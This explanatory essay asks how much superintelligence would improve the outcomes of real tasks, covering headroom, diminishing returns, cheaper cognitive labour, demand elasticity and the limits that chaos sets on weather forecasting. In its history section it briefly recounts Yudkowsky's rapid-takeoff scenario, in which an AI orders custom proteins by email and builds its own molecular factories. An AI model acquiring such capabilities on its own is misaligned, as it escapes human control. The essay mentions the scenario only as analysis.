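# How much would superintelligence improve the outcomes of real tasks?

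## What the question asks

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that clearly exceeds the most capable people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Most arguments about it concern when it will arrive and whether people could control it. The question here is how much better a real task, such as treating a patient or arguing a case in court, would turn out if a superintelligence did it instead of capable people. The improvement could be large or almost nothing, and it probably differs from task to task.

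Events in 2026 made the question less hypothetical. In the Noahpinion essay *What will more intelligence actually do?*, Noah Smith (2026) noted that an AI had just disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a mathematical claim open for 87 years. Yet people still drove to work, sat at a computer and collected a paycheck much as before, and productivity was growing at a decent but unremarkable rate. By November, when Smith wrote *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, an AI had also solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours.

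Smith discusses two explanations. The writer Ruxandra Teslo blames bottlenecks, meaning inputs that limit a result however plentiful or good the other inputs become. The AI researcher François Chollet suspects that intelligence itself has a ceiling and that clever people are already fairly close to it. He compares adding intelligence to making a ball rounder, which hardly changes the ball once it is nearly a perfect sphere. If Teslo is right, removing the bottlenecks will release gains that Chollet expects to be small. Smith still thinks AI could raise productivity enormously, because firms can copy machines and run them fast on huge amounts of data. That reply makes sense only if we distinguish better thinking from cheaper and more plentiful thinking.

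### Ability, outcome and cost

The outcome of a task is the result someone does the task to achieve, such as a patient recovering or a client winning a case. A test score measures ability under conditions the tester chose, and ability is only one of the things the outcome depends on.

Separating ability from outcome takes some care because several popular definitions of intelligence combine them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the risks of AI, usually uses such a definition. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", the ability to steer events toward preferred outcomes across many kinds of problem without wasting computation. Under that definition, it is logically necessary that a more intelligent system reaches better outcomes, or the same ones with less computation, so there is nothing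 left to find out about whether intelligence helps. Yudkowsky doubted that the definition suited his purpose and instead used a deliberately loose one, in which intelligence is whatever it is in brains that can play chess, price bonds and figure out gravity.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel ran into a different difficulty when he defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in a wide range of domains. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (Patel, 2026) recounts that someone asked him whether Donald Trump was then the most intelligent person in the world, with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin close behind. Office and allies help people achieve their goals, so his definition counts both as intelligence.

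The LessWrong post *Returns to intelligence* describes a wooden puzzle made by an MIT student, with twelve five-cube pieces and two dominoes that fit together into a cube four units on a side. He could not solve it, left it overnight in the graduate lounge, and found it solved in the morning. Decades later, Drake Thomas heard the story and worked out a solution in his head in about three hours. Very few people could do that, but somebody in the lounge had also solved the puzzle, by handling the pieces. A commenter objected that the story is evidence of large differences in ability, not of what ability brings about, and the author agreed.

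The marginal return to intelligence is how much the outcome improves when the intelligence applied rises a little and all else stays the same. Headroom is the gap between the best outcome people now achieve and the best outcome possible. Headroom limits the total improvement that more intelligence can bring, but two tasks with equal headroom can still have very different marginal returns. For example, a slightly more capable engineer designs a slightly lighter bridge, while a slightly more capable mathematician may make no progress on a proof until her ability passes some threshold, and then finish it.

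Cognitive labour has both a quantity and a quality. A firm increases the quantity by hiring another hundred competent engineers, and raises the quality by hiring one engineer better than any now living. Forecasts about AI often combine the two. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes "powerful AI" as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, running as millions of copies at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed. If such a system cured cancer, it would be hard to tell whether the quality or the quantity of its thinking was responsible.

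Amodei's argument about biology is ambiguous in the same way. He thinks fundamental tools such as gene editing would arrive ten or more times as fast with "a lot more talented, creative researchers", which could mean more researchers or more talented ones. He argues for both, saying that many of the discoveries could proceed in parallel and that smarter scientists would see connections their predecessors missed. A critic in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* complained that he appears to assume five to ten years with a million AIs that are only a bit smarter than the smartest people, though perhaps a hundred times faster, without any argument that progress would stop there. If the critic reads him correctly, most of the benefits he forecasts come from quantity.

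Developers can trade intelligence for more copies or faster ones. As Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* points out, they can use a better algorithm to run more copies of an AI, faster copies or more intelligent ones, and the best mix depends on where returns diminish.

Smith's examples of gains that need no higher intelligence are mostly gains in quantity. Firms can build more machine minds by reinvesting their output, as they do with any other capital. AI connected to sensors could also pick up know-how that is spread across many employees and that none of them could write down, like the know-how that makes the German company Zeiss so good at optical glass. His remaining example is harder to classify. Smith suggests that some phenomena follow "cloud laws", regularities too diffuse for a person to grasp or explain but which a machine could exploit. He credits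 this ability to computer-like memory, not raw intelligence. But a machine that finds patterns no group of people could find is thinking better by most standards, whatever the source of its advantage, so if cloud laws exist, they are a reason to expect high returns to quality.

### Three gains

An AI can improve on human work by producing a better result, by producing the same result for less money, or by producing it sooner or more often. Suppose a designer charges $100 for a design worth $150 to the client, which leaves the client $50 ahead. If the best possible design is worth $160, a perfectly intelligent designer who also charged $100 would leave the client $10 better off than that. A designer who produced the original $150 design for $5 would leave the client $95 better off.

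The order reverses if the best possible result is worth $1,000. Perfect intelligence at the same cost then adds $850, while the cheap designer still adds $95. In general, let V be the worth of the present result, V* the worth of the best possible one, C the present cost and c the new cost. Achieving the best possible result at the present cost adds V* − V, which is the headroom in money. Producing the present result more cheaply adds C − c, which can never exceed the present cost. In this example, the two gains are equal when the best possible result is worth $245.

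The cost of the work is everything the client spends on it, including labour, computing, materials, waiting and checking. An AI that thinks for free cuts the cost from $100 to $5 only if thinking accounted for $95 of it. A better result may also cost more to produce. In the first version of the example, the client should pay at most $110 for the perfect design, because above that price the ordinary design leaves the client with more money.

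How much a better result earns also depends on whether the buyer can recognise it. *Relative superintelligence and competitive dynamics* (Rinesi, 2026) simulated markets in which buyers can judge the knowledge embedded in a product only up to a limit. Producers with no upper limit on what they could make fared no better than ordinary experts, because buyers would not pay for knowledge beyond what they could judge. This follows almost directly from the assumption about buyers, so the simulation is more an illustration than a finding. The assumption suits legal briefs, since a client may be unable to tell a superb brief from a good one. It suits drugs less well, because a patient can recover without understanding the drug.

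A faster result is strictly a kind of cheaper result, because waiting has a cost, but speed can matter even when the bill stays the same. If the design loses $2 of value for each day of delay, cutting a twenty-day job to one day adds $38 to its value.

Doing the work more often can also produce a better result. At $5 an attempt, the client can commission twenty designs for the old price of one. Suppose each attempt independently has a one in twenty chance of producing the $1,000 design. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Many ordinary designers can therefore give the client much of what a brilliant one would, provided the client can pick out the best design cheaply. More attempts won't help if ordinary designers have no chance of producing the $1,000 design.

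### Cheaper work and the demand for it

The $95 figure assumes that the client keeps buying one design. Suppose instead that the client has five possible jobs, worth $150, $90, $60, $30 and $10. At $100 a job, only the $150 job is worth doing, and the client comes out $50 ahead. At $5 a job, all five are worth doing, and the client comes out $315 ahead. The lower price adds $265, of which $170 comes from jobs that were not worth doing before. If the headroom is small, perfect intelligence at the old price does not make any of those other jobs worth doing. Increasing the value of every job by the ratio of 160 to 150 raises the $90 job to $96, which is still less than its $100 cost.

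The size of this effect depends on the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one per cent. When the price falls, total spending stays the same if the elasticity is one and rises if it is above one.

Researchers have begun to estimate elasticities for AI itself, using data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many companies' models. Lisk (2026) found an average elasticity of about 0.78 under one assumption about the size of the potential market and about 1.10 under another, so the estimates fall on both sides of one. The table applies these estimates and some round numbers to a buyer who now buys one job at $100, assuming the elasticity stays constant as the price falls to $5. The buyer's gain is the sum, over each small drop in price, of the size of the drop times the number of jobs bought at that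 price.

| Elasticity | Jobs bought at $5 | Total spending | Gain to the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $5 | $95 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | $22 | $155 |
| 0.78 | 10.3 | $52 | $219 |
| 1 | 20 | $100 | $300 |
| 1.1 | 27 | $135 | $349 |

These figures are rough, because the estimates concern the price of running AI models, which is only part of the cost of most jobs, and a twentyfold fall in price goes far beyond day-to-day variation. Still, the gain more than triples from the top of the table to the bottom, so a forecast that ignores demand could be badly wrong.

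Some of the measured response is also customers switching between suppliers. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found short-run price elasticities just above one for a given model from a given provider. When one provider cuts its price, it draws customers from others selling the same model, so total demand should respond less. The researchers therefore see little scope in the short run for the Jevons paradox, in which more efficient use of a resource raises total consumption of it. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports much larger responses to discounts on two OpenAI models in the summer of 2026, with daily use rising 5.6 times for one and 13.8 times for the other. But most of the market share they gained came from other companies' models, so the jump overstates the amount of new work. Short-run estimates also cannot capture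 the larger response that could come over several years, as firms reorganise around cheap AI.

Prices have fallen far enough for the question to matter. Demirer and colleagues report that the price of a model as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, fell by a factor of about 1,000 in two years. On 30 July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of one model by 80% and of another by 20% (Willison, 2026). OpenAI gave part of the credit to its own AI. *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* reports that a more capable model made the same results cheaper through work on low-level code, which helped reduce the cost of serving the model by 20%.

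The same market offers some evidence of what buyers will pay for quality. The price of any given level of capability collapsed, but the average price paid per token (a short piece of text, the unit of sale) stayed roughly constant. Demirer and colleagues take this as a sign that customers wanted better models and bought them instead of keeping the savings. But on an index where the best available model scored above 0.7 in December 2025, nine tenths of usage went to models that scored about 0.6 or less. Programmers used models averaging 0.51, and translators used models averaging 0.32. For many uses, the extra intelligence of the best models did not seem to justify the extra price. This evidence shows that tasks differ in how much quality is worth, but it covers only the models of 2025, so what buyers would pay for quality far above the human level remains an open question.

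### How the question developed

The earliest version of the question was about a single task, designing AI. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to surpass any person at every intellectual activity would also surpass people at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. This process, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, is now usually called recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky pointed out that the size of any explosion depends on what he called returns on cognitive reinvestment, or how much additional thinking ability comes from using thinking ability to build better minds. He compared this to the number k in a nuclear pile, the average number of neutrons that each neutron leads to. In the first man-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the neutron count doubled every two minutes, whereas with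 k below one the count would have levelled off.

One argument that growth in ability would level off is that returns might grow only as the logarithm of the work invested. An AI that invests 1,000 units of work then gets back about 6.91 units. If it adds those to the original 1,000 and tries again, it gets 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing. Yudkowsky cited human evolution as evidence against this, because large gains in cognitive performance did not take exponentially more selection. Either way, k describes how ability grows and doesn't measure how much that ability improves results. In Yudkowsky's scenario of rapid growth, the AI works out how proteins fold, orders custom proteins by email and soon has its own molecular factories. For this to happen, the AI must quickly become much more capable, and that ability must be nearly enough to achieve the other steps.

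In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022), a researcher at AI Impacts, questioned whether greater ability would produce better results. AI can vastly surpass people at a task only if the task leaves enough room for improvement above the human level, and Grace called the amount of room an open question: "My guess is a lot, but it isn't obvious." She suggested that forks are already about 95% as good as they can be, so no designer could make one twice as good, and she sorted other tasks by how much room they seem to have. She listed the amount of new cognitive labour as a separate unknown. AI systems that together slightly outdo the mathematician John von Neumann are a very different prospect from systems equal to a million human civilisations.

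Amodei gave the question its current wording. Economists speak of marginal returns to labour or land. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring pilots. Amodei proposed asking the same about intelligence: "how much does being smarter help with this task, and on what timescale?" He rejected both the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world in days and the idea that it would add very little. He listed factors that could hold it back, such as the speed of experiments. The timescale matters because intelligence can also be used to reduce these obstacles, for instance by inventing laboratory methods that replace slow experiments on animals. In a footnote, he applied the same reasoning to Good's intelligence explosion, writing that AI will probably help to build better AI, but that decreasing returns to intelligence will make the effect smaller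 than people imagine.

A year later the economist Benjamin Jones turned Amodei's phrase into a calculable quantity. In his model, from *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), AI's effect on a field of research depends on the share of research tasks it performs, its productivity at those tasks and the strength of the bottlenecks.

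## Headroom: how much better than people a task can be done

Jones's model takes AI's productivity at a task as an input. How high that productivity can go depends partly on the task, because no amount of intelligence can improve on the best possible result. Grace's tentative sorting of tasks by headroom is a good place to start, although it contains few numbers.

### Where there is room and where there is not

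People already do some tasks as well as they can be done. Two careful players always draw at tic-tac-toe, so a superintelligence playing by the rules would also draw against a careful player. It also couldn't solve a Rubik's cube much more reliably than people do, although it could solve one faster.

A different limit is that some products can barely be improved. Grace thinks forks are already close to perfect. A handle with prongs on the end provides most of the value, so a machine that improves forks twice as fast as human designers would only reach the best possible design sooner.

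Other tasks could in principle be done better, but improvement soon becomes intractable. Suppose that finding the best delivery schedule takes twice as much computing for every extra stop. A machine a thousand times as fast could then handle only about ten more stops in the same time, since ten doublings multiply the work by 1,024. Grace also puts weather forecasting in this group, because small errors in measuring today's weather grow until the forecast is useless. In the delivery example, the doubling comes from the method used, and a better method might avoid it. Mathematicians have proved that no method can avoid such growth for some problems, but for many practical problems nobody knows whether one could.

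Grace expects much more headroom in tasks where thinking time limits speed and finishing twice as fast is twice as good, and in tasks where people use inefficient methods. Before calculators existed, people could perhaps have predicted that a machine would beat them at arithmetic, because people can hold only a few digits in their heads and holding digits doesn't look intrinsically hard. Grace suspects that people improvise in much of their other thinking too. She notices that she uses her intuitions about water to think about macroeconomics, and probably imagines physical objects to think about mathematics. This is weaker evidence of headroom than the arithmetic example, because intuitions about water could still be close to the best way to think about an economy. She also lists contests, where there is plenty of room to beat people but one side's gain is the other's loss.

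Grace's guess that headroom is large is hard to check because her categories are easiest to apply where we know the best possible result, and for most tasks people care about we don't. We can't list every way of treating heart failure, for example, as we can list every possible game of tic-tac-toe. A single occupation also contains tasks of several kinds. A doctor setting a simple wrist fracture probably leaves little room for improvement, while one treating pancreatic cancer leaves a great deal, though it is unclear how much of it better thinking could reach. Even in mathematics, we didn't know there was room to do better than people on the Jacobian conjecture until AI disproved it.

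The gap also depends on whether the people being compared have tools, since people now get their best results with them. Grace points out that an AI artist would have been much faster than a human artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one of late 2022, who could use an image generator. She thinks tools close the gap most on large, one-off jobs. Someone who multiplies easily in her head will do it in the supermarket, where other people don't bother, but everybody uses a calculator for a big financial decision. If people keep getting each new AI ability as a tool, an AI working alone may lead them by less in advanced science than in a rapid exchange of messages.

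### Diminishing returns on which measure?

Whether returns to intelligence diminish can depend on which result one measures. Suppose an AI's accuracy on some kind of decision rises from 90% to 99%, then to 99.9% and 99.99%, so that each increase removes nine tenths of the remaining errors. The table shows how three results change. With accuracy p, a gambler who stakes a dollar at even odds on each decision makes an average profit of 2p − 1 dollars per bet, the chance of finishing a job of 100 steps that must all succeed is p¹⁰⁰, and the first mistake comes on average at decision number 1/(1 − p).

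| Accuracy | Profit per dollar staked | Chance that all 100 steps succeed | Average decision at which the first mistake comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $0.80 | about 0% | 10 |
| 99% | $0.98 | 37% | 100 |
| 99.9% | $0.998 | 90% | 1,000 |
| 99.99% | $0.9998 | 99% | 10,000 |

The gambler gets most of the possible profit by being right 90% of the time. Going to 99% adds 18 cents, going to 99.9% adds another 1.8 cents, and going to 99.99% adds 0.18 cents. In practice, people would soon stop betting against him at even odds. For the 100-step job, an AI with 90% accuracy almost never succeeds. Going to 99% adds 37 percentage points to the chance of success, and going to 99.9% adds more than 50. Returns diminish only after that. For a 10,000-step job they start to diminish even later, because an AI with 99.9% accuracy almost never completes it, while one with 99.99% accuracy completes it 37% of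 the time. In the last column returns don't diminish at all, since each tenfold cut in the error rate makes the run ten times as long.

The figures for the 100-step job apply when steps fail independently and nobody can repair a failure. If a reviewer catches nine mistakes in ten and sends those steps back, a worker who is right 90% of the time does about as well as one who is right 99% of the time without review. When work is easy to check, review can therefore replace a good deal of ability. A very accurate AI helps most where mistakes are hard to notice or impossible to undo, as in surgery.

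Even in the gambler's case, a more capable agent can keep gaining by moving on to harder questions. Suppose an improved AI has ten times the odds of success on every question, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Its success rate rises only from 99% to 99.9% on an easy question, but on harder ones it rises from 50% to 91%, from 10% to 53%, or from 1% to 9%. A second tenfold improvement raises the success rate on the hardest of these from 9% to about 50%. If there are equally many questions at every level of difficulty, and all are worth the same, each tenfold improvement adds as many correct answers as the one before, until the harder questions run out.

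The argument depends on how many harder questions there are and what they are worth. If the questions at each level of difficulty are together worth half as much as those at the level below, returns fall by about half with each level, but if the hardest questions include how to cure Alzheimer's disease, returns could rise. Some questions will also remain unanswerable because chance decides the answer.

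The measure of intelligence has a similar problem. Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, argues that AI developers have never justified their assumption that intelligence comes in amounts. He cites the psychologist Edwin Boring, who conceded in 1923 that intelligence, as something measurable, had to be defined, at first, as whatever the tests test. This matters because whether returns to intelligence diminish depends on the scale used to measure it. If an outcome grows as the square root of some ability score, returns to the score diminish. But if ability is redefined as the square root of that score, the same outcome grows in a straight line.

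Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject a single linear scale for a different reason. They expect AI to be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, so it may be impossible to rank two systems overall. Measuring the input in money avoids both problems. A developer can ask how much another million dollars spent on the AI would improve the outcome of a given task, without needing a unit of intelligence. But this measure combines the cost of making AI more capable with the value of the added capability, and that cost has been falling quickly.

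### Chollet's bound

In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Towell quotes a post in which Chollet compares intelligence to a ball. The comparison is a claim about headroom in thinking itself, whatever the task. Chollet rejects the idea of a future AI with an IQ of 10,000 and calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". A learner converts experience into the ability to handle new situations. It can waste less and less of its experience, but it can't extract more than the experience contains.

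*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet's paper on how to compare AI systems with each other and with people, already used this definition, describing intelligence as "a conversion rate". But at that time he saw "no a priori reason" to treat human efficiency as the upper limit, and he gave examples of tasks people do badly. For instance, people are good at finding a short route through a set of points, but they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb at finding the longest one. This is compatible with his claim that a bound exists, since people could be far below it. In 2026 he added the estimate that clever people are already fairly close to the bound, even if no individual has quite reached it.

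This estimate could leave a little room for improvement or a lot. Suppose the best possible learner needs 100 examples to master some skill. If people need 125, their ratio is 0.8, so Chollet's ball is nearly round and the best learner would need a fifth fewer examples than people do. If people need 10,000, their ratio is 0.01, so the ball is far from round and the best learner would need only a hundredth as many.

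Nobody has measured which case is closer to the truth. Towell takes the theoretical optimum to be Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every explanation a computer program could express and gives more weight to shorter ones. No real computer can run it, so there is no perfect learner to compare people with. As evidence in Chollet's favour, Towell cites human scores of about 85% on ARC, Chollet's set of abstract puzzles for testing learning from a few examples. These scores show that people learn the puzzles efficiently, but not how few examples an ideal learner would need or whether people do as well on problems that look nothing like the puzzles.

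Towell's main objection is that any optimum is relative to a set of problems. He relies on the No Free Lunch theorem, according to which no method does best on every possible problem. He argues that human minds suit the problems our ancestors faced, such as keeping track of a few companions or planning a few steps with a tool. They handle problems with hundreds of interacting variables badly, because people can consider only about seven things at once.

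The theorem covers every conceivable problem, including countless patternless ones that nobody needs to solve, so it can't show, as Towell wants it to, that people are far from the best possible performance on the problems they do have. It does show that Chollet needs to list the problems on which people are near the bound. Towell's example of AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts protein shapes, is more persuasive. A protein's shape depends on all its building blocks acting on each other at the same time, and researchers had worked on predicting it for decades, with supercomputers, before AlphaFold succeeded.

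Even if Chollet is right about the ratio, it limits results less than the image of the ball suggests. If learning grew in proportion to experience, a learner half as efficient as a person but with a thousand times as much experience would learn 500 times as much. Learning probably doesn't grow that way, but the example shows that a limit on efficiency doesn't by itself limit what a system can do. AlphaFold learned from a large collection of known protein structures, which on Chollet's definition is no sign of great intelligence, but it still gave biologists the shapes.

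### What machines add besides intelligence

In his answer to Chollet, Smith largely accepts that there may be a bound. He had raised the possibility himself a year earlier, remarking that the mathematician Terence Tao seems superhuman at mathematics but sounds like a fairly smart ordinary person when he talks about where to get lunch. AI might never recommend restaurants much better than a thoughtful human does. The gains Smith still expects come from memory, data handling and replication, none of which requires a better conversion ratio.

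Smith applies his point about unwritten know-how to refining rare earths, where Chinese firms have built up small chemical tricks over four decades. He imagines American refiners recording everything their workers do and letting an AI suggest many small changes. The plant would adopt the changes that worked and then try more. The AI would need to notice and remember a great deal and work quickly, but it may not need any ideas that a good chemical engineer couldn't have had.

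Chollet agrees that machines are faster and have better memory, but says that people can get most of these advantages from external tools. Towell thinks this is the weakest part of Chollet's case. A notebook can store 500 variables, but its owner still has to think about them a few at a time, and will miss a pattern that appears only when all 500 are considered together. Chollet could answer that AlphaFold is an external tool, built and used by people. Who gets the credit makes no difference to a biologist who needs a protein's shape, but it does affect estimates of headroom, because if what people do with specialised AI counts as human performance, people have already achieved some of the gains that one might otherwise expect from superintelligence.

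Replication is the least controversial advantage in principle. *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion* (2017), a blog post replying to Chollet's earlier scepticism, argued that a simulated population of average humans would speed up scientific discovery if it were larger and ran faster than the real one. However, Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, is sceptical that large numbers of agents working in parallel would bring dramatic increases in capability. Extra copies help most when the work divides into parts that can be done at the same time.

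Smith's cloud laws, the regularities that only a machine could exploit, challenge Chollet more directly. If they exist, adding more people doesn't help, because a group can only combine what its members can notice and tell each other. Smith's evidence is that researchers spent decades looking for the principles behind language and made little progress, and then AI models learned to write fluently without anyone being able to state the rules.

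Language models show that a machine can pick up regularities that no one can write down. They are weaker evidence of headroom, since people could already speak and write. The models made fluent text cheap to produce, but it was no more fluent than a good writer's. AlphaFold is a better example, because it reached a result that people had not been able to reach by other means. Smith suggests that plasma, turbulent air and perhaps whole economies could follow similar regularities. Engineers already control many machines they can't fully model, using simple rules that react whenever a reading drifts, so they may already have some of the benefit that knowing these regularities would bring. It is unclear whether economies have any stable pattern to find.

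### Quality that buyers cannot recognise

A task can have headroom that no seller has a reason to use. Suppose the client in the earlier design example can't tell the best possible design, worth $1,000, from one worth $200 before buying. The client will pay at most $200 for either. If the better design costs even slightly more to produce, the seller will make the $200 one, and the other $800 of possible value won't be created.

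Rinesi defines superintelligence as whatever exceeds what a given market can evaluate and reward. His simulations compare three kinds of market. In what he calls platform markets, most clearly social networks, buyers reward only simple products. When AI makes production cheaper in these markets, prices collapse and quality stays the same, even for producers capable of much more. In ordinary markets, prices also fall, but quality rises to roughly the most that buyers can understand. AI leads to breakthroughs only in markets where buyers always pay more for higher quality, such as biotechnology and high-end industrial technology, and only for producers whose own organisation doesn't limit what they can make.

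On this account, the same AI could do little more than cut costs for a newspaper that publishes on a social network, yet be very valuable to a company working on an unsolved medical problem. But the simulations assume that AI changes producers' costs and not buyers' judgement, and buyers can use AI too. A client who can't assess an AI-written contract could ask another company's AI to look for faults in it. That helps only if the client trusts the second AI, and checking a contract may be nearly as hard as writing one.

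Sellers can also avoid the problem when quality shows up in use. An engineer with a better design for a ship's hull can ask for a share of the fuel savings, which the shipowner can check from fuel bills without understanding hydrodynamics. This is much harder when results are rare or noisy. A lawyer who raises a client's chance of winning from 60% to 70% will still lose three such cases in ten on average, and a client with one case can't tell her from a slightly worse lawyer. She may earn nothing extra for being better, but her client is still more likely to win. A cheap enough AI could provide this kind of quality even if clients paid nothing extra for it.

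### New tasks

All these limits apply to tasks that people already do. Intelligence can also be used to invent new tasks, and a forecast that only adds up the headroom in existing ones misses their value. This resembles the lump-of-labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work to share out. Suppose perfect performance would raise the value of ten tasks from $100 to $105 each, adding $50 in total. Inventing one new task worth $200 would add four times as much.

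Before anaesthesia, for example, a skilled surgeon could amputate a leg in a few minutes, so there was little to gain from doing it faster. There was much more headroom in what the patient wanted, which was to survive, preferably with the leg. Anaesthesia and antiseptics allowed surgeons to do slow, careful operations that nobody would have attempted before.

The objection is right that small headroom in existing tasks doesn't limit the total value of intelligence. But much of its appeal depends on describing tasks too narrowly, such as making a fork instead of eating a meal, or amputating a limb instead of helping the patient recover. Broader descriptions cover more of the inventions, but they also make the outcome depend on more than thinking. For example, surgeons learned which operations worked by performing them on patients and waiting for the results. Some new tasks also don't need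 better thinking. Forecasting the weather by simulating the atmosphere became practical once machines could do the sums fast enough, though a person could have done any one of them.

Grace argues that one very capable mind would invent less than people expect when they confuse what a person can do with what a society can do. Everyone's technology comes from the accumulated work of millions, and a single person adds almost nothing to it, so someone twice as smart as any other human would not have technology twice as good. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with von Neumann among them. Grace allows for exceptions in fields where few people work or where progress depends on the few most capable. Elsewhere, to match what large groups of people already invent, an AI would have to be far smarter than a person, or somewhat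 smarter and running as a very large number of copies.

Grace imagines that if headroom is small, science would have a brief golden age, in which AI quickly makes the discoveries that have just come within reach and then slows down as they run out. Research would stay extremely fast only in fields where thinking had been the main constraint, and she doubts that medicine is one of them.

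## Prediction and persuasion: limits set by chance and by other people

A forecaster who reasons perfectly can still be wrong because the data may not determine what will happen, and an excellent argument can fail because the other person isn't listening. Prediction and persuasion are therefore natural places to look for tasks with little room for improvement, and two prominent sceptics of superintelligence, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, chose them for that reason.

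### Irreducible error

Irreducible error is the part of a prediction's error that no reasoning can remove, given the obtainable data. Suppose the best possible use of today's data gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. Forecasters often measure their errors with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. Someone who says 70% scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it doesn't, which averages 0.21. Someone who says 60% averages 0.22. In general, if the chance is p and the forecast is f, the average score is p(1 − p) + (f − p)². Better reasoning can shrink only the second term, so in this example it removes less than a twentieth of the 60% forecaster's error.

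Better data can shrink the first term. A radar image might raise the forecast chance of rain to 95% or lower it to 10%, and either forecast would be less uncertain. Noahpinion quotes Clifford Sosin as saying that a smarter reasoner fills the gaps between known facts but "doesn't produce new facts". This is true of reasoning alone, although a smarter reasoner may also be better at choosing which facts to collect.

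For real events we don't know p, so we see only the total score. A forecaster who averages 0.21 could be perfect, or could be making large mistakes on questions that were easier than they looked.

### Weather

Weather is the best-studied case. The growing measurement errors that Grace mentioned are an example of chaos, in which small differences between two states of a system grow large. A weather forecast is useless once it is no better than predicting the average for the time of year.

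Suppose errors in temperature double every day, and a forecast becomes worthless when the error reaches 10 degrees. If we know today's temperatures to within a hundredth of a degree, the forecast lasts about ten days, because the error takes about ten doublings to reach 10 degrees. Instruments ten times as accurate would add 3.3 days, and another tenfold improvement would add 3.3 more. Returns to accuracy diminish steeply, but accurate enough instruments could extend the forecast to any date.

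The traditional, more pessimistic view is that errors in small features of the weather grow especially fast, so each improvement in measurement extends forecasts by less than the one before. If the first tenfold improvement added 3.3 days and each later one added half as much as the last, all possible improvements together would add no more than 6.6 days, however intelligent the forecaster.

People often credit the usual limit of about two weeks on weather forecasts to Edward Lorenz, who described the butterfly effect. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) instead traces it to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model. Later studies changed the limit only a little. A 2019 study estimated that cutting current errors in forecasts' starting conditions by 90% would extend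 useful forecasts in the middle latitudes to about 15 days.

Vonich and Hakim challenged the limit using GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they repeatedly ran a forecast, compared it with the weather that followed, and adjusted the starting conditions slightly to reduce the error. The adjustments were about as large as meteorologists' usual errors in estimating the state of the atmosphere. After ten days, the adjusted forecasts had 86% less error than the originals. In 61 cases where the researchers fitted the adjustments to a longer period of weather, the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days and showed some skill for 33.

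Nobody could have issued these forecasts at the time, because the method requires knowing what happened next. It is also unclear how much the adjustments corrected errors in the starting conditions and how much they compensated for flaws in GraphCast itself. Only the first kind of correction should help a different model. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted conditions to another model, Pangu-Weather, the error after four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. Part of the difference may arise because Pangu-Weather takes in less of the adjusted information, but some of GraphCast's improvement probably came from compensating for its own flaws.

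A superintelligent forecaster would have to work out the right starting conditions from the measurements available that day. Vonich and Hakim do not have a method for this. When they applied their average correction to every forecast, the error fell by only 1–2%, so almost all the benefit came from corrections specific to the day. Better thinking could perhaps double the range of forecasts if weather stations and satellites already record enough to infer those corrections; otherwise, forecasters will need better instruments.

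*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) points out that researchers have shown the full effect only with GraphCast, and argues that the two-week limit applies to predicting the complete state of the atmosphere. Some broad patterns could stay predictable for longer. That might be enough to tell a farmer whether next month will be dry, but not whether it will rain on a particular day.

### What a perfect forecast is worth

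Suppose a farmer must decide whether to plant a crop. Planting gains 100 if the weather is good and loses 50 if it is bad, and the chance of good weather is 0.6. Planting without a forecast is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 50 = 40 on average. With perfect foresight, the farmer plants only when the weather will be good, which is worth 0.6 × 100 = 60 on average. The difference of 20, called the value of perfect information, is the most that any forecast can be worth to this farmer, however intelligent the forecaster.

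Most forecasters are worth much less than the maximum possible. Suppose a forecaster is equally likely to be right whether the weather turns out good or bad, and the farmer plants only when the forecaster predicts good weather.

| Forecaster's accuracy | Average result of following her | What she is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 36 | 0 |
| 80% | 44 | 4 |
| 90% | 52 | 12 |
| 100% | 60 | 20 |

A forecaster with 70% accuracy is worth nothing to the farmer, who does better by ignoring her and always planting. Her forecasts become useful only above 75%. Each percentage point beyond that adds the same 0.8, so a perfect forecaster is worth 20. If chaos limits everyone to 80%, however, the best possible forecaster is worth only 4.

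The ceiling also applies only if the farmer's options are fixed. Suppose a plant breeder develops a hardy seed that gains 80 in good weather and 50 in bad. Always planting it gains 68 on average without any forecast, which is more than the farmer could gain from the old seed with perfect foresight. If the farmer can buy both seeds, perfect foresight raises the average gain from 68 to 80, so the value of perfect information falls from 20 to 12. An intelligent planner may therefore achieve more by finding options that depend less on the weather than by improving the forecast.

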